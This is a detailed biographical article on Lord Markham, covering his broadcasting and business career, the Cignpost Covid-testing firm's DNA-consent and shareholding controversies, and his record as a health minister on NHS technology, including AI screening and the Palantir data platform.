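# Lord Markham: business career, health minister and Conservative technology spokesman

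## Television, retail and public boards: his career before 2020

Nicholas Markham, Baron Markham (born 13 February 1968), is a British businessman and Conservative politician. He spent most of his working life in television and advised two government departments before he became a health minister in September 2022. He left office when the Conservatives lost the July 2024 general election. From September 2024 until July 2026 he was the opposition spokesman on science, innovation and technology, including artificial intelligence.

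Markham is a life peer, appointed for life to the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, with a title that is not inherited. He has never sat in the elected House of Commons. By convention British ministers sit in one of the two houses, so a prime minister who wants an outsider in government can give that person a peerage. Markham received his about two weeks after he became a health minister. He was a Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State, or "junior minister" for short, the lowest of the three main ministerial ranks. The members who speak officially for the government or for an opposition party are its frontbench. In 2024 Markham became a shadow minister, an opposition frontbencher who answers the government on one subject.

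The dates of his earlier posts come from UK Parliament's career page, *Lord Markham*. That page doesn't list Inview Technology, so the dates for that company come from the Companies House register entry, *INVIEW TECHNOLOGY LIMITED*.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1990–1998 | Councillor, Westminster City Council; deputy leader from 1995 |
| 1997–1999 | Chief financial officer, Laura Ashley |
| 1999–2004 | Director, Carlton Television and then ITV plc |
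| 2004–2012 | Chief executive, Top Up TV (the start date is doubtful) |
| 2006–2022 | Co-founder and chair, Safe Haven, a homelessness charity |
| 2009–2019 | Director, Inview Technology |
| 2012–2018 | Lead non-executive director, housing ministry |
| 2018–2022 | Chair, London and Continental Railways |
| 2020–2022 | Lead non-executive director, Department for Work and Pensions |
| 2020–2022 | Co-founder and chair, Cignpost Diagnostics, a Covid testing firm |
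| 2022–2024 | Junior health minister |
| 2024–2026 | Shadow minister for science, innovation and technology |

### Westminster council and Laura Ashley

Markham joined Westminster City Council, the local authority for much of central London, in his early twenties. He chaired education from 1993 to 1995, a few years after the inner London boroughs began running their own schools, and then chaired finance until 1997. He was also deputy leader from 1995 until he left the council in 1998.

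For the last part of that time he was also chief financial officer of Laura Ashley, the clothing and furnishings retailer. He stayed about two years. His official biography on the government's website, *Lord Markham CBE*, lists the job without describing his work there, though it makes much bolder claims about his years in television.

### Carlton, ITV and the origins of Freeview

In 1999 Markham moved to Carlton, which dominated ITV along with Granada. ITV was Britain's main commercial channel and was then still a network of regional companies. According to the biography, he "developed the concept of Freeview" with the BBC and ran Carlton's merger with Granada.

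Freeview is the package of subscription-free digital channels that British households receive through an ordinary aerial. This kind of broadcasting, called digital terrestrial television, began in Britain in 1998 on six multiplexes, frequency bands that each carry several channels. ITV Digital, a pay-television company owned by Carlton and Granada, held the licences for three of them. On 27 March 2002 it filed for administration, in which outside insolvency specialists take control of a failing company. It had about 1.2 million subscribers, according to Crown Castle (2002), the transmission company that carried its signal. In May the regulator, the Independent Television Commission, invited bids for the three licences.

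The BBC, ITV and Channel 4 first tried to bid together. A day before the deadline, The Media Leader's *BBC Set To Join With BSkyB For Digital Bid* carried reports that the talks had collapsed over how to divide the licences. According to Shah (2002), in *BBC teams up with Murdoch in bid for digital terrestrial television licences*, the deeper disagreement was over pay television. ITV and Channel 4 wanted some paid channels alongside the free ones. The BBC is funded by the licence fee, a compulsory charge on households that watch television, and it feared that joining any pay platform would give a later government grounds to make it a subscription business. So it bid with Crown Castle and brought in the satellite broadcaster BSkyB (Sky) as a partner.

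ITV and Channel 4 then bid against them through a new company, the Digital Terrestrial Alliance, which applied for two of the licences. ITV (2002) announced that these applications depended on the success of a separate application for the third licence, made by a company with the placeholder name Newincco166. Newincco166 was the company for the paid channels. David Chance, a former Sky executive who sat on Granada's board, was assembling that part of the bid.

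On 4 July 2002 the Independent Television Commission awarded one licence to the BBC and two to Crown Castle, out of six applications. According to its *ITC announces decision on digital terrestrial television* (2002), the two leading bids had "largely similar free-to-air offerings", so it decided on other grounds, including the winners' marketing plans, their approach to the old service's technical faults and their determination to continue for the full twelve years. Analysts quoted in The Irish Times' *BBC and BSkyB win digital licences* thought it would have been difficult to give the licences back to ITV's owners, whose ITV Digital had collapsed owing the Football League millions of pounds.

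Freeview launched that October, and by spring 2004 more than 3.5 million households watched it on their main set. The National Audit Office's *The BBC's investment in Freeview* (2004) attributes its development to the BBC and Crown Castle, working with BSkyB. The three owned the marketing company in equal shares. In their response, printed with the review, the BBC's governors dated the idea of a wholly free platform to 2001/2 and did not credit ITV with any part in it.

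Some evidence still supports Markham's version. ITV was negotiating with the BBC until days before the deadline, the free part of ITV's bid was much like the winning one, and the regulator even referred to ITV's bid as "Freeview Plus". A Carlton director could well have worked on such a plan in talks with the BBC. Years later Digital TV Europe's *Nigeria switchover strategy could be duplicated across Africa, says Inview* described him as "one of the architects of Freeview", though it rests on an interview with him. But his name is in neither Shah's report nor the regulator's decision, and the service that reached the public came from a consortium that had beaten his employer to the licences. The biography gives no indication that ITV and the BBC backed rival bids.

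The statement about the merger is better supported. In October 2003 the government allowed Carlton and Granada to merge, subject to conditions on advertising sales. The merger put all of ITV in England under one owner, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Later that month The Media Leader's *Senior Carlton Executive To Oversee ITV Integration*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Markham, then Carlton's director of strategy, would be integration project director, responsible for combining the two companies and ITV's central network office under a 100-day plan. He reported directly to Granada's Charles Allen, the chief executive of the merged company, according to WARC, a marketing information service.

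Markham was chosen partly because of office politics. Granada's side was to hold 68% of the new company. A week earlier, a group of large shareholders had forced Carlton's chairman, Michael Green, to give up his plan to chair it, and his departure left no Carlton executive on the main board. Putting someone from Carlton in charge of the integration was a way to reassure nervous staff that this was still a merger and not a takeover. Markham ran the integration under Allen, but others decided the terms of the deal and who would run the new company.

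### Top Up TV

Markham left ITV in 2004, and the company he went on to run grew out of the bid that ITV had lost in 2002. Chance remained interested in paid channels after the regulator rejected his application. He and Ian West, another former Sky executive, began renting capacity from broadcasters that already had it. Chance also kept his ties with ITV, and 4rfv's *Carlton & Granada agree ITV PLC board* (2003) lists him among the non-executive directors of the merged company.

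Top Up TV sold extra channels to people who had Freeview. It held no multiplex licence, so it leased space on other broadcasters' multiplexes, chiefly from Channel 5. It fitted ten channels into space for about five by showing them at different times of day. The signal was encrypted, so viewers needed a Top Up TV card and a set-top box with a card slot. When the service opened on 31 March 2004, a subscription cost £7.99 a month plus a £20 connection fee, according to The Media Leader's *Top Up TV Confirms End Of March Launch Date*, for channels including E4, UKTV Gold and the Discovery Channel. Sky's most popular package had cost £37 a month in 2002. One of the ten channels, Turner Classic Movies, showed films, but Top Up TV offered no premium film or sport packages because its founders were targeting viewers who did not want them.

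Top Up TV's difficulty was that few Freeview boxes had a card slot. Greg Dyke, who was the BBC's director-general when it won the Freeview licences, wrote in an early 2006 newspaper column, *The sky's the limit for Top Up TV if it plays*, that almost none of the boxes sold in the first couple of years had one. That left Top Up TV with the old ITV Digital boxes still in people's homes, about 290,000 of them when he wrote. By then, roughly 1.2 million of the eight million Freeview boxes sold, some 15%, had a slot.

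Top Up TV's subscriptions grew quickly at first and then levelled off. It signed up 20,000 people in its first month, against a break-even target of 250,000, according to The Media Leader's *Boost For Top Up TV As Subscriber Figures Revealed*. It had 160,000 subscribers by February 2005, and a year later it expected to reach its target that summer. In July 2013, a few months before it closed, it had about 200,000.

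Meanwhile the space Top Up TV rented had become valuable. Freeview's success meant that a broadcaster could earn more from a free channel with advertising, and Channel 4 had agreed to pay £12 million a year for a single slot. Late in 2005 Channel 5 bought into Top Up TV, and Dyke presumed it wanted some of its own capacity back. With capacity so valuable, it made sense for Top Up TV to drop most of its live channels, which it did from the end of 2006. It instead broadcast programmes overnight to the hard disk of a special recorder, for subscribers to watch when they liked.

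Top Up TV had sold live football since August 2005, when the broadcaster Setanta began offering individual Scottish league matches through it. A full Setanta channel followed in 2007, and the sports channel ESPN replaced it in 2009 after Setanta failed. Ofcom, which had replaced the Independent Television Commission, then reviewed pay television and required BSkyB to offer Sky Sports 1 and 2 wholesale to its competitors. Top Up TV began selling them alongside ESPN on 2 August 2010. Viewers could now buy Sky's live football through an aerial, without a dish or a Sky subscription, much as Dyke had imagined for the company four years earlier. Top Up TV's position was still weak, because it depended on two larger rivals. Sky owned the channels, and BT, which was selling the same channels to its own customers, owned the capacity that carried them.

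In 2013 BT took the two Sky channels off the terrestrial network. Top Up TV lost them on 1 July and lost ESPN a month later. It stopped broadcasting on 31 October and sold its subscriber business to Sky, but kept running the encryption system, which BT used for its own sports channels, until June 2015. Markham had already left the company in 2012, according to Parliament's dates.

Markham may have raised money for Top Up TV and built it up, but he did not found it. Reports of the time and Dyke both name Chance and West as the founders, although Markham's official biography describes it as a company that "he established on the back of venture capital". Markham was not its first chief executive either. In 2004 The Media Leader's *Top Up TV Confirms Appointment Of Freeview Manager* quoted West as deputy chairman and chief executive, and West still had the title that June, in Satellite Today's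 *Top Up TV CEO Hopes To Benefit From BSkyB’s Freesat Move* (2004). Parliament's date of 2004 may mark the year Markham joined in some other role, or he may have succeeded West within months. He was certainly chief executive in the later years, since his entry in the company register for Inview, whose board he joined in December 2009, gives his occupation as "Ceo Top Up Tv".

The biography also describes Top Up TV as the world's first successful pay-television company on digital terrestrial. Earlier ventures in Britain, Spain and Sweden had all failed. Top Up TV was on air for nine and a half years, longer than ITV Digital. Whether it succeeded depends on its profits, and near the end it had fewer subscribers than its original break-even target, which is a discouraging sign.

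### Inview Technology

Inview, a Cheshire company, made software for set-top boxes and had supplied the system behind Top Up TV's overnight programmes. Markham was its chairman by February 2014, when Digital TV Europe's *Inview names former Man Utd chief to board* (2014) quoted him welcoming Martin Edwards, the former chairman of Manchester United, to the board.

Inview's largest known venture was in Nigeria, where the broadcasting regulator chose it in April 2015 to provide the national digital television system, according to Advanced Television's *NBC Nigeria selects Inview for Freesat* (2015). Every household would buy a subsidised box for about $5. As with Top Up TV, the box could decode channels only with authorisation, so the state could use it to collect a licence fee of about $5 a year, and pay-television companies could sell their own channels through it. Markham told Digital TV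 Europe that the aim was "to take the Freeview copybook" and add an internet connection. Inview estimated that 100,000 of 150,000 homes had converted in Jos, the pilot city, and another 100,000 in the capital, Abuja, in its first month. Nigeria had some 20 million homes with television. The switch had not yet reached Lagos, which had 40% of the country's television advertising market, and neither of the big pay-television operators had signed up.

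Markham resigned as a director on 11 November 2019. Inview went into administration on 18 November and remained there until 9 November 2021, according to Companies House. The official notice, The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2019), gives the same start date, so the date of March 2020 sometimes given for the collapse is wrong.

### Safe Haven and the public boards

Alongside his television work, Markham co-founded Safe Haven, a charity that houses homeless people in London, and chaired it from 2006 to 2022. According to the biography, it raised £33 million by a method that "securitises housing benefit" and needs no government grants or donations. This means raising a lump sum from investors in return for future housing benefit, which the state pays towards the rent of people on low incomes.

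In such a scheme, the charity raises money from investors to buy or lease homes, which it lets to homeless people who qualify for housing benefit. The benefit covers the rent, and because the state pays it every month, investors can treat the rent as fairly safe. The charity uses the rent to run the homes and repay the investors with interest. To illustrate the scale with invented terms, £33 million borrowed at 5% over 30 years would cost about £2.1 million a year, which is the whole rent on some 165 homes at £250 a week, without allowing for repairs or empty weeks. The biography omits the real terms, the investors and the number of homes.

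This arrangement lets a charity house people at once, without waiting years for donations. Taxpayers still pay, but through the benefit over decades rather than through a grant at the start. The charity also takes on a risk it would not face with a grant, because it still owes the repayments if the government cuts the benefit or homes stand empty.

Markham's first role at a government department also involved housing. From 2012 to 2018 he was lead non-executive director at the housing ministry, which has been renamed more than once since 2012. A lead non-executive director is the senior outside adviser on a department's board, who questions ministers and officials about plans, spending and risk but has no executive power. Markham also chaired the ministry's audit and risk committee. From 2020 to 2022 he held the equivalent post at the Department for Work and Pensions, which is responsible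 for housing benefit, while still chairing Safe Haven.

Between 2018 and 2022 he chaired London and Continental Railways, a state-owned company under the Department for Transport that redevelops land around stations, at sites including King's Cross in London and Mayfield in Manchester. According to the biography, under him the company concentrated on railway land for housing, "making it equivalent to a UK top 10 housebuilder". However, providing land is an early stage of housebuilding, and the biography gives no number of homes planned or finished to compare with housebuilders' figures.

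By 2020 he was chairing a state company and a charity and advising a government department, and that year he also took on a role at Cignpost. In the Birthday Honours of June 2022 he became a CBE (Commander of the Order of the British Empire) for services to the economy and government.

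## Cignpost: Covid testing, customers' data and a minister's shares

Markham's next company originated in the first weeks of the Covid pandemic. In spring 2020 he and Denis Kinane, a dental scientist, set up Project Little Boat, a charity to supply protective equipment and Covid tests. It was named after the small private boats that helped rescue soldiers from Dunkirk in the Second World War.

The consultancy iESE, whose chief executive sat on the project's board, said volunteers looked for protective equipment and tests, studied how to clean used equipment so that staff could wear it again, put laboratories in touch with each other and raised money. They bought mainly through contacts in China and had already supplied Poland. They could also provide a machine that gave a test result in under an hour, which they thought might suit airports. iESE called the project a not-for-profit group rather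 than a charity. It named Steve Whatley, later a director of Cignpost, as one of the founders, and did not mention Markham.

Markham first drew press attention for this work on 4 April 2020, when The Guardian reported his warning that Britain risked losing an offer of 400,000 South Korean test kits a week. The offer had reached him through a contact, and officials wanted to check that the kits worked before buying them. HSJ, the health service trade journal, reported in *Covid test firm founder made health minister* (2022) that Markham called this "perfectly reasonable" but predicted that "we will get gazumped", meaning that another buyer would get in first. He had reason to worry about delay, since many countries were trying to buy tests that month, but if the kits had missed infections, infectious people would have gone back to work.

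### What Cignpost sold

Markham, Kinane and Whatley then founded Cignpost Diagnostics, in June 2020 according to HSJ. Markham chaired the company and led its commercial side. It first tested staff for employers whose work could not be done from home, such as sports organisers and television producers, so that events and filming could go ahead. Its clients included Netflix, the BBC and golf's PGA European Tour.

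From September 2020 Cignpost also targeted the travel industry. Under the name ExpressTest it sold tests directly to the public, with walk-in centres at sites including Heathrow and Gatwick, and charged holidaymakers £35 for a test. By November 2021 it had sold as many as three million tests, according to press reports. At £35 each, those would have brought in £105 million, but that is only a rough guide to the size of the business, because three million is the top of an outside estimate and £35 was the price for holidaymakers.

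Whatley said that Cignpost had no government contracts. This distinguishes it from the companies that sold tests and equipment to the state during the pandemic. Its sales still depended heavily on government policy, because many travellers bought tests only to satisfy official rules.

From September 2020 the company also sponsored an all-party parliamentary group on business in the pandemic. Such groups are made up of MPs and peers and have no official status. PoliticsHome's *Covid Testing Company Sponsored Parliamentary Group Which Called For Additional Testing Requirements* put the sponsorship at tens of thousands of pounds. Whatley co-chaired the group's steering committee and was the only outside speaker at its first meeting. In March 2021 the group backed a plan to reopen venues if everyone attending took a Covid test a day or two beforehand, with customers or organisers paying.

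Markham spoke to the group himself in January 2021. According to the minutes, he presented Cignpost's work with sporting events to MPs and events companies, and described his job as "working particularly on the sales and commercial side". He was promoting a testing company to MPs while also advising a government department, as lead non-executive director at the Department for Work and Pensions. The two roles did not obviously conflict, because that department did not set testing policy.

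Whatley told PoliticsHome that Cignpost had not used the group to further its commercial interests and had never worked for any of the event organisations that attended. The group's chairman, the Conservative MP Ben Everitt, went further, saying the company had not worked for any organisation that attended. His claim is hard to reconcile with PoliticsHome's report that Heathrow attended a session in October 2020 and Cignpost later won a deal to test passengers there. Cignpost doesn't seem to have earned anything from the group's testing plan for events, since it never carried out mass testing at events.

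### Swabs and DNA

In mid-November 2021 The Sunday Times reported that Cignpost planned to sell its customers' DNA. A nose or throat swab picks up some of the customer's cells along with any virus. The test detects only the virus, but a laboratory could later analyse the DNA in the cells.

Customers could agree to this without knowing it. To buy a test, they had to tick a box accepting a privacy policy of 4,876 words. The policy linked to a research programme's information sheet, which contained the details about DNA. The sheet allowed Cignpost to keep "biological samples" and the DNA from them, and to analyse swabs to "learn more about human health". The company could share DNA and other personal information with universities and private companies, and it "may receive compensation" for doing so. It could keep customers' data indefinitely.

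The newspaper passed its evidence to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and Cignpost then removed the reference to the research. TravelMole's *Testing firm faces DNA investigation* (2021) reports that the regulator asked whether the company had been open about its intentions. Steve Wood, the deputy commissioner, said that people should be told "in a clear, open and honest way" what would happen to their DNA.

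British law gives genetic data extra protection. A company that relies on consent to use it must get explicit consent, and must ask for that separately from its other terms. Having customers tick one box to accept a long policy, with the important part in another document, looks like a poor way to get explicit consent. Many customers also needed a test to travel, so they could not easily refuse.

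Cignpost said that it was in "full compliance" with privacy law and had invested heavily in protecting customers' data. This addressed security, although the complaint was about consent. The company later seems to have gone further. In February 2022 a reader commenting on *Privacy Violating COVID Tests* (Schneier, 2022), a post on a security expert's blog, quoted a statement from the ExpressTest website that Cignpost "does not process or store customers' DNA for any purpose". A reader's comment is weak evidence of what the website contained, and a statement in the present tense would not rule out earlier storage.

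The investigation has no known outcome. The documents gave Cignpost permission to sell customers' DNA, which is a fair reason to criticise the company, but there is no evidence that it ever did so.

As chair, Markham shared responsibility with the other directors for how the company treated its customers. There is no evidence that he wrote or approved the research document, or that he knew how the website obtained consent.

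### A health minister with shares in a testing company

Markham stepped down as chair of Cignpost in 2022, the year he became a health minister, but kept his shares. ExpressTest was then on the UK Health Security Agency's list of test providers, according to HSJ. The agency is part of the Department of Health and Social Care, which he was joining. Being on the list did not mean having a contract, and England had ended its testing rules for travellers that March, so the department had less influence over the company's sales than it would have had a year earlier.

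The Ministerial Code, which governs ministers' conduct, requires them to avoid any conflict between their duties and their private interests, including one that "could reasonably be perceived to arise". A minister may therefore have a problem under the code if he owns part of a company whose value his department's decisions could affect, even if he does nothing to favour it.

On 23 January 2023 The Guardian reported that Markham had a large stake in Cignpost Investments, one of the group's companies. Labour and the Liberal Democrats criticised him for it. He had declared the shares in the House of Lords register of interests, but his biography on the department's website did not mention Cignpost.

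The government had stopped publishing its own list of ministers' interests by that point, so the list was no help. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministers' interests oversees the list and advises ministers on what to do about shares and directorships. Lord Geidt resigned as adviser on 15 June 2022 and Sir Laurie Magnus took over on 22 December, according to the Institute for Government's *Independent adviser on ministerial interests*. Markham was appointed on 22 September, so he spent his first three months as a minister with no adviser in post. Magnus had been in post for a month when The Guardian published its report, and he was still adviser when Markham left office.

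Magnus wrote in his introduction to the Cabinet Office's *List of Ministers' Interests* (April 2023) that during the gap each department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant, had dealt with ministers' interests, and the Cabinet Office could advise on precedent. Markham therefore had some supervision in the autumn of 2022, but nobody outside the civil service was checking the arrangements.

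The April list was the first to include him. It said that, six months after his appointment, he was "in the process of divesting" his shares in Cignpost Investments, and a blind trust or similar arrangement was still being set up. A representative sat on the company's board to look after his interests until he had sold his shares. Magnus, writing about ministers in general, said he was content that their conflicts "have been, or are in the process of being, resolved".

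By December 2023 the blind arrangement was in place, but the Cabinet Office still said, in the same words as in April, that Markham was in the process of selling his stake in Cignpost. In a blind arrangement someone else manages a minister's investments, and the minister doesn't know from day to day what they are. This works well for a portfolio of ordinary shares, but it offered little protection with Cignpost, because Markham knew he owned the stake and was trying to sell it. The useful protection was to keep him away from decisions that could affect the company's value.

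### Permission to return

Markham had not managed to sell his shares when he left office on 5 July 2024, and he soon wanted to return to the company as a paid non-executive director. Former ministers had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) before taking such jobs. ACOBA's reply, *Business Appointment Application* (2024), is a letter dated November 2024 about Express Test Investments, part of the Cignpost group. By then the business had moved from Covid tests to health screening and medical checks for the staff of companies such as Mercedes. Markham was to help set its commercial strategy and agree its budget.

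He told ACOBA that he had tried and failed to dispose of his shares while he was a minister. He said he had also kept in close contact with the permanent secretary and the independent adviser so that his duties would not conflict with the company's interests. There was no adviser during his first three months, so he could only have been in contact with the permanent secretary then. He said that he had not met the company as a minister, taken part in decisions specific to it or held sensitive information about it.

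DHSC confirmed his account and told ACOBA that it had closely monitored his responsibility for testing and diagnostics because of the shares. He had made decisions on a programme for using AI in screening, which the department believed was outside the company's field. He had also been the minister for finance and commercial matters, so he knew the department's diagnostics budget. DHSC thought this knowledge would soon lose its value, because it covered only the rest of the 2024–25 financial year and the new Labour government was setting its own budgets.

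ACOBA concluded that there was a low risk that the job could reasonably be seen as a reward for decisions he had made in office. It did not describe every risk as low. It was also concerned about his inside knowledge and about the contacts he had made as a minister, which could help the company win private customers. It thought that four conditions would deal with these risks:

- He must not use privileged information from his time as a minister, meaning official information that is not public. This condition has no time limit.
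- For two years after leaving office, he must not lobby the government or its agencies, including the NHS, for the company. Nor could he use his government contacts to influence policy, win business or funding, or give the company any other unfair advantage.
- For two years, he must not advise the company on bids or contracts that relate directly to the work of the government or the NHS.
- For two years, he must not lobby people he had come to know as a minister in other governments and organisations to win business for the company.

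The second and third conditions also covered the company's parent companies, subsidiaries, partners and clients. All three two-year conditions ended in July 2026. A separate House of Lords ban on paid lobbying applies to him for as long as he is a member.

ACOBA published the letter as *Advice Letter* (2025) on 3 September 2025, ten months after its date. It published such advice once a former minister had taken up a job or announced it.

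The letter is good evidence of what Markham asked for, what he and DHSC told the committee and what conditions he accepted if he took the job, but weaker evidence of how he behaved as a minister. ACOBA relied on his statements and on those of DHSC, which was vouching for its own precautions, and the letter does not show that ACOBA checked either against documents. It also omits why the sale failed, whether anyone made an offer and what the shares were worth.

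The phrase "specific to Express Test" also matters, because a minister can stay out of every decision about one company and still help decide how much the NHS spends on diagnostics or how far it uses private providers. Either could change a screening company's value. DHSC told ACOBA that it had monitored his role in testing and diagnostics, but it could have done so without removing him from that role. A list of the papers and meetings that officials had kept from him would have settled the matter, but the letter does not include one.

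## Health minister in the House of Lords, 2022–2024

Prime Minister Liz Truss appointed Markham as a minister at the Department of Health and Social Care on 22 September 2022. He was not yet a member of either house, so he could work in the department but could not answer for it in Parliament. His peerage began on 7 October, according to UK Parliament. He was introduced to the House of Lords on 10 October, when he swore allegiance to the monarch and could then speak and vote.

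Truss announced her resignation ten days later. Rishi Sunak kept Markham in his post, which he held until 5 July 2024, the day after the general election. In November 2023, after only fourteen months in the job, Markham told the Lords that he was the longest-serving health minister then in office.

In the Lords he answered for the whole department, because its other ministers all sat in the Commons. Over eight days that November he replied to debates on children's mental health, the solitary confinement of autistic patients and the NHS's 75th anniversary, according to Parallel Parliament's *National Health Service* (2023), which reprints Hansard, Parliament's official record. He also took two sets of regulations through the house. One gave NHS bodies more freedom to choose providers of clinical services without a competition, which the department thought could save up to £230 million. The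 other covered private Covid testing companies, so he began by declaring his interest in Cignpost, which he said the changes did not affect.

His own portfolio covered the NHS's buildings, technology, finances and purchasing. The government's description of the post, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for the Lords)*, includes new hospitals, cyber security, fraud and car parking. He also signed off the department's consultancy contracts. He approved nearly all of them, but thought the need for a minister's signature stopped officials from proposing weak ones.

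The post carries less power over technology than that list suggests. NHS England, the national body that manages the health service, runs the big programmes and signs the contracts. Trusts, the local organisations that run hospitals, control most of the technology budget. In March 2023, Markham told MPs on the Health and Social Care Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that he was not making big changes to the strategy he had inherited. He wanted to turn it into products, each with a launch date and a named person in charge, and he carried a laminated card listing the features planned for the NHS App.

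### AI in diagnosis and screening

The NHS does not have enough specialists to read its scans and images. At the same hearing, Tim Ferris, NHS England's director of transformation, described one way a clinic in Birmingham deals with this. A photographer takes pictures of a patient's skin, software analyses them, and a dermatologist then checks them on a screen, assessing two or three times as many patients as in person. The doctor still makes the decision because the software is good at recognising harmless marks but much worse at identifying suspicious ones.

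In a Lords speech of June 2023, printed in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2023), Markham said that the government had put £123 million into 86 AI projects. He thought the NHS might not survive the century in its present form without such technology. He did not think the problem was a lack of inventions, and repeated the joke that the health service "has more pilots than British Airways". He described how a small company that had succeeded in one hospital then had to sell its product separately to more than a hundred trusts. He wanted the NHS to buy some technologies centrally, and pointed companies to a new website that explained the rules of four regulators.

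The £123 million scheme was under way before he became a health minister, so he deserves little credit for starting it. The decisions on AI screening that DHSC described to ACOBA are the best evidence that he did more than speak for this field.

In January 2025 the Labour government put the spending at £113 million and said that the 86 technologies had been live in 40% of acute trusts, according to Parallel Parliament's *Diagnosis* (2025). A further £21 million fund from Markham's time was supporting AI for chest X-rays and CT scans in over half of acute trusts by April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cancer*. Breast screening is further behind; the department was still testing AI there in March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Breast Cancer* (2026).

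Preet Kaur Gill, then the minister for health innovation, promised in July 2026 that every trust would have the chest X-ray software by the end of the Parliament. The rest of her evidence, in the Science and Technology Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), was close to Markham's speech three years earlier. She said that the NHS was brilliant at innovating but struggled to adopt what it had tested, and that trusts kept repeating each other's assessments of the same product. Markham had correctly identified this obstacle, but his central buying had not removed it.

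### The NHS App and patient records

The NHS App lets patients in England book appointments, order prescriptions and see their medical records. By March 2023 it had about 30 million users, many of whom had downloaded it for the Covid pass they needed to travel. Markham wanted to give them a reason to keep using it before they lost interest. Patients were queuing on the phone at 8 a.m. for a GP appointment. He imagined an app that would ask about their symptoms, direct them to a GP, a pharmacist or another service, and book the appointment.

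NHS England built the app, and Markham pressed for a fixed list of features and a timetable. Patients ordered 2.4 million repeat prescriptions through it in April 2023, according to his written answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2023). HTN's *NHS App to include mental health and MSK tools* (2023) reported his forecast that June that the first mental health and musculoskeletal products would reach the app within the year, with no referral needed. In November he told the Lords that missed appointments had fallen by 10% where patients booked digitally and got reminders. Labour kept the larger aim he had described in 2023, to make the app the main way into the NHS, and it was still a target in 2026, with a date of 2028 set by the party's ten-year health plan of July 2025.

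Giving patients access to their records was harder, because GPs are legally responsible for the records they hold and some opposed it. In June 2023 Markham said that only 25% of GPs were giving access through the app. By December the NHS was extending it to everyone, and Lord Allan, a Liberal Democrat, asked about patients who might be forced to show their records to someone else, such as a violent partner (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Markham accepted that access could harm a minority. His safeguards included letting patients hide parts of their record, extra login checks and a facial scan that fails if a second person is in the picture (Parallel Parliament, *NHS App*, 2023). The login checks would stop someone from getting in secretly, but they do little for a patient who is forced to log in and hand over the phone. Hiding the record in advance protects such patients better, but only if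 they think to do it.

Each hospital trust chooses and buys its own electronic records system, typically for tens of millions of pounds, and in early 2023 the government was topping up the budgets of the last 17 trusts without one. Markham told MPs that he would require trusts to have certain functions but let them choose the supplier. He had a second card listing seven things that every hospital should be able to do, and officials had just scored each trust against it. When asked how he would help trusts that could do only one of the seven or none, he said "we do not have the answer yet".

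By November 2023 nine in ten trusts had an electronic record system, but a system alone does not make a hospital digital. In June 2026 Matt Hennessy, the data chief for the NHS in Greater Manchester, still distinguished organisations with mature technology from those that had relied on spreadsheets and written records.

### The Federated Data Platform

A hospital may keep its waiting lists, operating theatre timetable, bed numbers and discharge plans in systems that do not communicate with each other. The Federated Data Platform sits on top of these systems. It answers a manager's question by drawing on several of them at once, as the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt explained in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). If a patient cancels an operation, for example, staff can see who else on the list is ready to take the slot.

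"Federated" means that each trust has its own copy of the platform and stays legally in charge of its data. As an example of national use, Markham told MPs that the platform could help find people who have lost their spleen and need a pneumonia vaccine. Software could search nameless records from across the country, identify those patients by a code and pass the code back to their GPs, who could match it to a name and send an invitation.

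NHS England opened the competition to supply the platform in January 2023. It expected to pay £360 million over five years and another £120 million for two extra years, according to the Faculty of Clinical Informatics paper *NHS Federated Data Platform*. That November it chose a consortium led by Palantir, an American software company, with partners including Accenture and PwC (Powell, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, 2026). The price was about £330 million over seven years. A panel of assessors scored the bids, and a minister said the NHS ran the process independently (Parallel Parliament, *NHS*, 2026). Markham was responsible for the programme and defended it in Parliament, but he did not choose Palantir. He had told MPs that he had seen no detail of the bids.

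Many peers distrusted Palantir because of its work for armies and intelligence agencies, and thought it had an unfair head start. It had supplied the NHS's Covid data system since 2020, and in June 2023 NHS England gave it another contract, worth about £25 million, without a competition. In the exchange that followed, printed in Parallel Parliament's *NHS Procurement* (2023), Baroness Brinton complained of repeated closed contracts and of two senior NHS staff who had moved to Palantir. Lord Clement-Jones quoted the Doctors' Association UK's phrase "monopoly lock-in", meaning that the more hospitals came to depend on Palantir's software, the harder it would be for another company to win a contract.

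Markham replied that it was "the opposite". Hospitals needed a working system until the new one was ready, and only the existing supplier could provide it. With that settled, he argued, the assessors could choose the best bid without worrying about a gap in service. The contract had a break clause and terms for handing over to a new supplier. This was a reasonable defence of the stopgap, but it did not address the advantage Palantir had gained from three years inside the NHS. He forecast the dates fairly well, expecting an award in September, or around autumn, and a working platform by April 2024. The contract began in March.

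He was firmest on whether Palantir could see patients' records, but his answers changed. In April 2023 he wrote that the company had no access to data, "identifiable or otherwise", on the software it licensed to NHS England (Parallel Parliament, *Palantir*, 2023). In June he told the Lords that there were "no circumstances" in which Palantir or any other supplier would be able to see individuals' data. In August he wrote to the MPs' committee that the supplier would have no access except in "carefully controlled circumstances of system maintenance" (Markham, *NHS Federated Data Platform*, 2023).

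The August answer is the most believable, since somebody has to maintain the software. In June 2026 his Labour successor in the Lords, Baroness Merron, disclosed that three Palantir contractors had administrative permissions on NHS England's system for collecting national data. She explained in her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), that this system replaces patients' identities with codes before the data goes to the platform. The contractors work under NHS England's instructions, and there is no evidence that any has misused a record, but "no circumstances" was still too strong.

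Patients in England can register a National Data Opt-Out, which stops the NHS from using their confidential information for research or planning, but not for their own care. Baroness Hayman told Markham that 48% of adults said they would probably opt out if a private company ran the platform, which would leave large gaps in the data. In his August letter, he wrote that the opt-out did not apply to the trials of Palantir's software because they supported patients' direct care.

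Care and planning are harder to separate than that, because the same waiting list is used to decide whom to operate on tomorrow and to work out how many theatres a region needs next year. NHS England also had trouble explaining the distinction. In Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* (2023), a peer asked why an easy-read leaflet said that patients could not opt out when the main web page said that the NHS would respect opt-outs. Markham replied that officials had refined the web page after feedback. According to UK Parliament's *Medical Records*, by June 2026 the government was also telling patients that they could object under data protection law to the use of their data. An objection is weaker than an opt-out, because an organisation can refuse it if it has compelling grounds.

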